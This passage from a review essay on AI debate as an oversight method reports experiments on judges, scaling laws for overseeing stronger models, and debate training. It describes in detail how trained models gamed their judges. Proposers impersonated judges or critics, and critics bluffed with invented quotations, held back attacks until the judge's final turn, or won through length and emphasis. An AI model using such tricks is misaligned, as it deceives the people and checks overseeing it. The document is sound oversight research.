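An accuracy of 57.6% is still poor for a choice between two statements, and far from the 90% that Barnes and colleagues had wanted. Developers could get more accurate verdicts by combining judges. When the researchers put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and took a majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after.

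Language models did less well out of the same debates.

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Among the models, only GPT-5.2's rise and Gemma's fall are statistically significant. The paper's title says that weaker models do not correct their judgments through debate, which is a little too sweeping. Most of these models were already right about most of the facts, so debate had few errors to correct and many chances to turn a right answer into a wrong one. When the researchers instructed models to hold a true or false belief about the topic, two improved significantly, GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1%. But a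 model may keep a false belief because it was instructed to, so it is hard to know what these results show about persuasion.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps judges most when it gives them information they lack, and less when it has to overturn something they believe. That fits the results from experiments with hidden passages. If so, people may have gained more from learning facts about aircraft than from following an argument and seeing where it failed. The experiment can't separate these two effects. It also can't show whether the second and third rounds mattered, because everyone gave their second answer after the whole debate.

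### Debaters who argue against their own beliefs

The case for debate assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, but a model assigned the false side may believe what it is saying. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) therefore measured the debaters' beliefs first. They asked four models 300 moral and other contested questions, several times and in different words, and kept the 145 that every model answered consistently across wordings. The models then debated both sides, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as judge.

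All four models won more often when they argued for what they believed. Language models tend to have similar moral opinions, so these debaters may often have been arguing for what the judge believed too. The result is therefore weaker support for debate than it would be if sincerity alone explained the wins. When both debaters wrote at once, the judge chose the same side of a question in 84.5% of its verdicts, whoever was debating. The researchers take this consistency as a sign that the judge's own beliefs mattered a great deal.

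GPT-5 compared individual arguments without knowing what the models that wrote them believed. It preferred the arguments that models had written against their own beliefs, finding them clearer and more relevant. These arguments also contained more evidence and more attacks on the other side. The debaters could therefore argue well for positions they rejected, and a judge who rewards well-made arguments would have favoured those positions.

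The experiment also gives the clearest evidence that later messages can change verdicts. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won significantly more often than chance in all but one of the match-ups. The questions had no agreed answers, so this advantage can't be explained by the second speaker being right more often. Elasky and colleagues avoided it by having both sides write at the same time, which may be one reason their later rounds changed so little.

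These results come from one judge, and nobody can measure its accuracy on questions of this kind. They show that a judge can respond to who spoke last and to agreement with its own views, but not how often that leads to mistakes on questions of fact.

### When the gap widens

In oversight, the debaters may be far more capable than the judge, and most of these experiments used modest gaps. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate what happens as the gap grows. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to escape control and the other tries to prevent it, and rated the models with Elo scores, a system from chess. If the overseer's rating is G and its opponent's is H, the overseer's chance of winning is

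1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

A player rated 400 points below an opponent wins about one game in eleven. The researchers rated each model separately for each role in each game, then fitted lines relating these ratings to the model's general ability, which they took from a public leaderboard. They used the lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points above the overseer in general ability, if the overseer could work up to it through models of intermediate strength.

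The estimated success rates were 13.5% for Mafia (a game of hidden identities), 10.0% for finding hidden malicious code, 9.4% for a simulated escape from an AI company, and 51.7% for debate. Elasky and colleagues mention that debate's rate is the highest of the four, but the comparison is misleading because a debate judge who tosses a coin is right half the time, while a random player almost never wins the other games. Debate's rate is only 1.7 percentage points above chance, and Engels and colleagues note that it settles at about 50% as the gap grows.

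The fitted lines are more encouraging for a set of questions about common misconceptions. More capable judges did better on these, and more capable debaters were no more successful at misleading them, possibly because the liar's opponent improved along with the liar. On one of the other three question sets, however, more capable judges did hardly any better. The 51.7% is also a projection from early 2025 models, and the debaters had only a prompt telling them to win.

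Elasky and colleagues found that debate needs debaters who are stronger than the judge. When they replaced the larger Qwen judge with one as strong as the debaters, the benefit of debate over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. Scores in debates hardly changed, but the new judge did almost as well without a critic. Engels and colleagues appear to contradict this finding, but the two findings concern different measures. A wider gap in ability gives the critic more to contribute, which increases the possible benefit of debate, but it also makes the judge less able to use the contribution, which lowers the chance of a correct verdict.

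If so, debate should help most when the gap between judge and debaters is intermediate. Carro and colleagues read the 2024 results of Kenton, Siegel and colleagues this way, because debate could reduce accuracy both when the judge was much weaker than the debaters and when it was the same model. Their own results fit only loosely, since small open models got worse but people, who presumably knew much less than the debaters, improved. People and small models differ in too many other ways for that comparison to show where the useful range ends, and no experiment here varied the gap while holding everything else fixed.

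Developers could test for the range directly. Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring whether the critic grades a small sample of answers, already known to be right or wrong, more accurately than the judge does, and reading some transcripts to see whether the judge checks what the critic says. This takes little work and would have flagged both pairings in which debate failed. But there may be no such sample for the answers that most need a critic, and a judge who checks carefully on easy problems may trust whoever sounds more confident when the problems are too hard to check.

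## Whether judges hold up when critics are trained to win

The debaters in those experiments received no reward for winning. In training, the judge's verdict becomes the reward, so any habit that wins verdicts grows more common, whether or not it has anything to do with the truth. A weakness in the judge that rarely matters with ordinary critiques can then decide most verdicts.

Suppose a judge accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, but 90% of wrong answers that appeal to "a standard result". If a model uses that phrase in 1% of its wrong answers, the judge accepts 20.7% of its wrong answers overall, and a test would hardly reveal the weakness. But the judge accepts wrong answers with the phrase more often than right answers without it, so training that rewards acceptance favours the phrase. Once the model always uses it, the judge accepts 90% of its wrong answers, although the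 judge has not changed. The same can happen with critiques, where the habit that training rewards might be length, confidence or invented detail.

### Training against a judge without a critic

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small language models, the proposers, on school arithmetic problems and rewarded them whenever a fixed judge model accepted their answer as correct. The judge saw the problem and the solution, but not the correct answer or any critique. The table shows the smaller proposer's results before and after 150 training steps, on problems it had not trained on.

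| Judge | Answers that were right | Answers the judge accepted |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |

The wrong answers looked like ordinary work. The best judge accepted one in which the larger proposer correctly calculated that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but then gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

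When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger proposer improved by about five percentage points, so the judge had probably been limiting its improvement. Judges that were better at telling correct answers from wrong ones before training were fooled less. But nearly all of them were at least as large as the proposer, so the experiment provides little evidence about judges that are far weaker.

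A more capable judge isn't a complete defence either. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that models trained against judges that reason before ruling learned to write adversarial outputs. These outputs scored well with a stronger reference judge and on Arena-Hard, a common benchmark, so tricks learned against one judge can work on others.

People can be fooled in the same way. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (not the team that tested recursive self-critiquing) showed that RLHF can reward convincing answers that are factually flawed. Liu and colleagues also used a crude kind of optimisation in their experiment on rhetorical tricks, regenerating each manipulated debate until it moved at least one of six model judges towards the manipulated side and moved none away. The tricks then worked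 on people, who had played no part in the selection. The experiment had no unselected version for comparison, so we can't tell how much the selection added.

### Adding a critic to the training

Debate is supposed to help because the critic trains too. If the proposer discovers a trick, the critic earns a reward for exposing it.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) gave early evidence that judges can hold up when critics are trained to win. Judges became more accurate after a model was trained to debate itself on reading questions with two possible answers. An earlier attempt by Radhakrishnan had found no significant gain. In the 2024 experiment, however, the researchers assigned the sides, so a debater had to defend the wrong answer half the time. They measured the judges' accuracy, not whether the model learned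 to give better answers.

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this second possibility in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is RLHF with a model as the rater, and reward hacking means earning reward through the rater's mistakes. A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class learned to play both proposer and critic. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers never updated. The problems had single final answers and resembled those of a well-known American mathematics competition. The judge alone could solve about 66% of them. The proposer's accuracy started slightly below that and soon exceeded it.

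For each problem, the proposer wrote a solution and the critic attacked it. The judge then ruled eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If it sided with the proposer six times, the proposer earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. A third version rewarded the proposer for matching the correct answer, which gives a rough upper limit on what any judge could achieve.

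The researchers also tracked the judge's reliability, using the Matthews correlation coefficient. If H and M are again the numbers of right answers the judge accepts and rejects, and A and R the numbers of wrong answers it accepts and rejects, the coefficient is

(H·R − A·M) / √((H + A)(H + M)(R + A)(R + M)).

The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one who guesses. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right. If the judge accepts 60 of those and 10 of the wrong ones, the coefficient is 0.52. If the judge later accepts 65 right answers and 25 wrong ones, it falls to 0.15. The proposer's reward has risen from 70% to 90%, although it still gets only 70 answers right.

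Something like this happened in the baseline, where the proposer's reward kept rising while the judge became steadily less reliable. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers, which served as the upper limit, reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and that limit.

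A two-point gain is small. It matters more that accuracy lasted, because developers who have no correct answers to check against can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

### What the proposer learned

Without a critic, the proposer learned to write fake remarks from the judge or a nonexistent critic. About 90% of solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

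In one problem, a boss puts nine letters, one at a time, on top of a secretary's pile. The secretary types the top letter whenever there is time, and has typed the eighth letter before lunch. The solver must count the possible typing orders after lunch. The proposer got 2⁷ = 128 by assuming that the ninth letter always arrives next and is typed first after lunch. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary may already have typed the ninth letter, or it may arrive at any later point. The judge accepted the proposer's solution, which included the claims that the critic could find no flaws and that the problem was an "easy win".

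With a real critic, the proposer stopped impersonating people, although it still relied on shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. When the researchers told it to give wrong answers, training led it back to solving the problems, and accuracy peaked at about the usual level. They consider this a mild test, because a model that had learned to deceive might be harder to correct than one that had only been told to answer wrongly.

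These results show that a critic can help without any reply, because the main comparison had none. But the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter in the debate runs to keep them stable, and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. Slower training alone could delay judge exploitation, and they report no baseline at the lower rate. The slowdown probably doesn't explain everything, since accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and then held. The researchers acknowledge that their 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak is too high, because they calculated it as if repeated attempts at one problem were independent.

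It is unclear why training with debate plateaued below training on correct answers. Part of the reason may be that the critic couldn't convey what it knew to the judge. In a separate experiment, only the critic was trained. When its reward was based on the correct answers, it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. When the reward instead depended on leading the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The judge may have been too rarely swayed by critiques, or its verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from.

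### The critic that won by writing more

The experiment worked only after the researchers restricted the critic. In early runs, the critic wrote much longer messages and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long critiques. Kenton and colleagues say in their summary that accuracy collapsed. When the critic wins whether the answer is right or wrong, the proposer gains nothing by answering correctly.

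The researchers then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the critic's reward in proportion to any excess. The critic could still reason privately at any length. All three limits gave similar accuracy, but at 150 words the critic used more bold type and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated.

Kenton and colleagues expect debate training to teach players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. One reason is that the critic moves second, so it can fit its attack to the solution, while the proposer has to write something that will withstand any attack. A word limit removes only one way of exploiting this advantage, and it may prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error. The limit suits mathematics problems with short solutions better than the several-thousand-page contract, where a serious flaw might take pages to explain.

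Prompting the critic to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions didn't restrain it for long. Early in training it often confirmed them, but by the end it rarely conceded and behaved just like a critic prompted to make the strongest case against the solution. It found some genuine gaps, but it also complained about harmless ambiguities, such as whether a problem involved real or complex numbers. Those complaints usually didn't persuade the judge.

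The researchers aren't very worried about a critic that lies, because they would discard it after training and keep only the proposer's first answer. That is reasonable as long as false critiques don't distort what the proposer learns. A developer who wants to keep the critic to assist human reviewers would have to worry about its lies.

### Better answers from a worse judge

Carro and colleagues cite another 2026 experiment, by Wells and colleagues, in which debaters trained against a weaker judge became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, and the judge was Llama 3.1 8B. The proposer's accuracy rose throughout training, while the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

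The critic had learned to condemn every solution as incomplete or inadequate, in strong language and often without identifying an error. The extra round in four-message debates gave it a new way to mislead the judge. It sometimes agreed at first that the solution looked correct and attacked only in its last message, when the proposer could no longer reply. A judge as strong as the debaters resisted the critic for longer, but it too began to reject more correct solutions.

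The proposer kept improving, which is possible because what it learns depends on how much more often the judge accepts right answers than wrong ones. Suppose a harsh critic cuts acceptance of right answers from 80% to 40%, and of wrong answers from 50% to 5%. The judge now rejects most right answers, yet being right raises the proposer's chance of acceptance by 35 percentage points instead of 30. If the critic becomes so persuasive that the two rates fall to 2% and 1%, the proposer has almost nothing to learn from. Wells and colleagues' critic seems not to have reached that point, but the early runs at DeepMind went past it.

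Kenton and colleagues point out that the debaters in this experiment could already solve most of the problems, and think this is why Wells and colleagues weakened them by limiting their reasoning. Each setup was also run only once. The results are still a reason not to measure only the proposer's accuracy, which can rise while the judge becomes less reliable.

Developers could also reward a critic only for objections that something other than the judge confirms. In *RLAC* (2025), a critic learns to pick out one fact in a text that is probably wrong, such as a detail in a biography, and an external validator checks it, so the critic gains nothing from sounding certain. But the hardest answers to oversee are those for which nobody has a validator. Diverse panels of judges might also make any single trick less effective, though Carro and colleagues found no significant gain from panels of language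 models, even with untrained debaters.

### Selecting critiques instead of training a critic

Training both sides is expensive, so Gould, Martin and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment imitated it with best-of-N sampling in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026). They took 50 answers to each question from Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 50 critiques of each answer. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, then estimated how likely each answer was to be right given each critique. To imitate a proposer and a critic who have learned to win, they chose the answers with the highest estimates and the critiques that lowered the estimate most.

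If the judge's favourite of N answers has rank N and its least favourite has rank 1, the best of n random draws is the answer with rank r with probability

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With ten draws from 50 answers, the judge's favourite is selected 18% of the time, compared with 2% for a single draw. This is enough to reveal some exploitation of the judge. On programming questions, choosing answers by the judge's estimate alone raised that estimate but lowered accuracy.

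Adding a critic removed this effect, and selecting its strongest critiques made no further measurable difference. If that held in general, the benefit would come from having a critic at all, and developers could get it without the risks of training a critic to win.

The study's opening figure covers only ten programming questions, chosen because the model got them right in at most 60% of trial attempts. Ten questions are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The full study covers 28 questions in programming, logic puzzles and Lean proofs, plus 30 chosen at random from those the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. The pattern was similar throughout, which makes it less likely to be an accident of the first ten. The researchers still call their evidence on the critic inconclusive, because their estimates become noisier as the selection becomes stricter.

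Stricter selection did help on five of the ten programming questions, where the strongest critiques were better at finding inputs that made the program fail. One question was about the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a star with N arms of M points each, starting from the centre. The proposer guessed the formula NM(NM + N − 1). For two arms of one point each, this gives 6, but the correct figure is 5, because the first move reaches one of the points and reaching the other takes four more moves on average.

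In a weak critique, the critic tried this case, also got 6 and concluded that the formula worked there, so the judge still gave the answer a 59% chance of being right. In the strongest critique, the critic got 4 and said this refuted the formula, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. Gould and colleagues count this as a successful counterexample, but the critic's figure was also wrong, so the judge reached the correct verdict through a false calculation. Selecting the critiques that most persuade the judge does not select for correct reasoning, even when it leads to better verdicts.

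The finding about fixed critics also seems to conflict with the DeepMind study, where proposers trained against a fixed critic in preliminary runs did no better than proposers trained without one. Kenton and colleagues concluded that both sides must train together. The two results may be compatible, because a proposer in training has thousands of chances to learn what a fixed critic misses, while choosing among 50 existing answers can't produce a new strategy.

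Best-of-N selection also can't discover a habit that works on every question, because it selects for each question separately. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of their data, skill at persuading the judge carried over to new problems more easily than skill at mathematics. They suggest this may be because a judge's weaknesses are the same on every problem, while the mathematics differs. The best-of-N results are therefore stronger evidence that a critic helps than that it doesn't need training.

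A reader's follow-up analysis suggests why an ordinary critic did so well. Averaging the judge's estimates over many unselected critiques produced a large gain, but choosing the most damaging critique usually added little. Much of the benefit may have come from having the judge evaluate the answer several times, which doesn't require a critic trained to win.

### When a reply helped

Kenton and colleagues found no advantage in letting the proposer answer the critique when they used the standard judge. The reply helped only after they weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its explanation to fewer than 50 words. The weakened judge was least accurate without a critic, more accurate with one, and most accurate when the proposer could also reply. In that last case, it was nearly as accurate as the standard judge with a critique alone.

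The transcripts suggest that the reply helped by limiting the damage the critic did. Against the weakened judge, the critic mostly bluffed by inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. In one debate with a reply, the critic vaguely urged the judge to examine a step in calculus. The proposer truthfully answered that the step was standard and correct, and the judge accepted the solution, but a proposer with a wrong step could have written the same reply. Proposers also learned to use capital letters and accuse the critic, so training had made both sides more manipulative even as the verdicts improved.

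In the best-of-N study, replies raised accuracy on programming questions and logic puzzles but lowered it on Lean proofs, where the judge became more favourable to the proposer's answers. The judge had to decide whether each proof would pass Lean's checks, but it could not run Lean. It could test a reply about a program by working through an input, or a reply about a puzzle by looking at the grid. But if the proposer insisted that a theorem existed in Lean's library under a certain name, the judge could not look it up.
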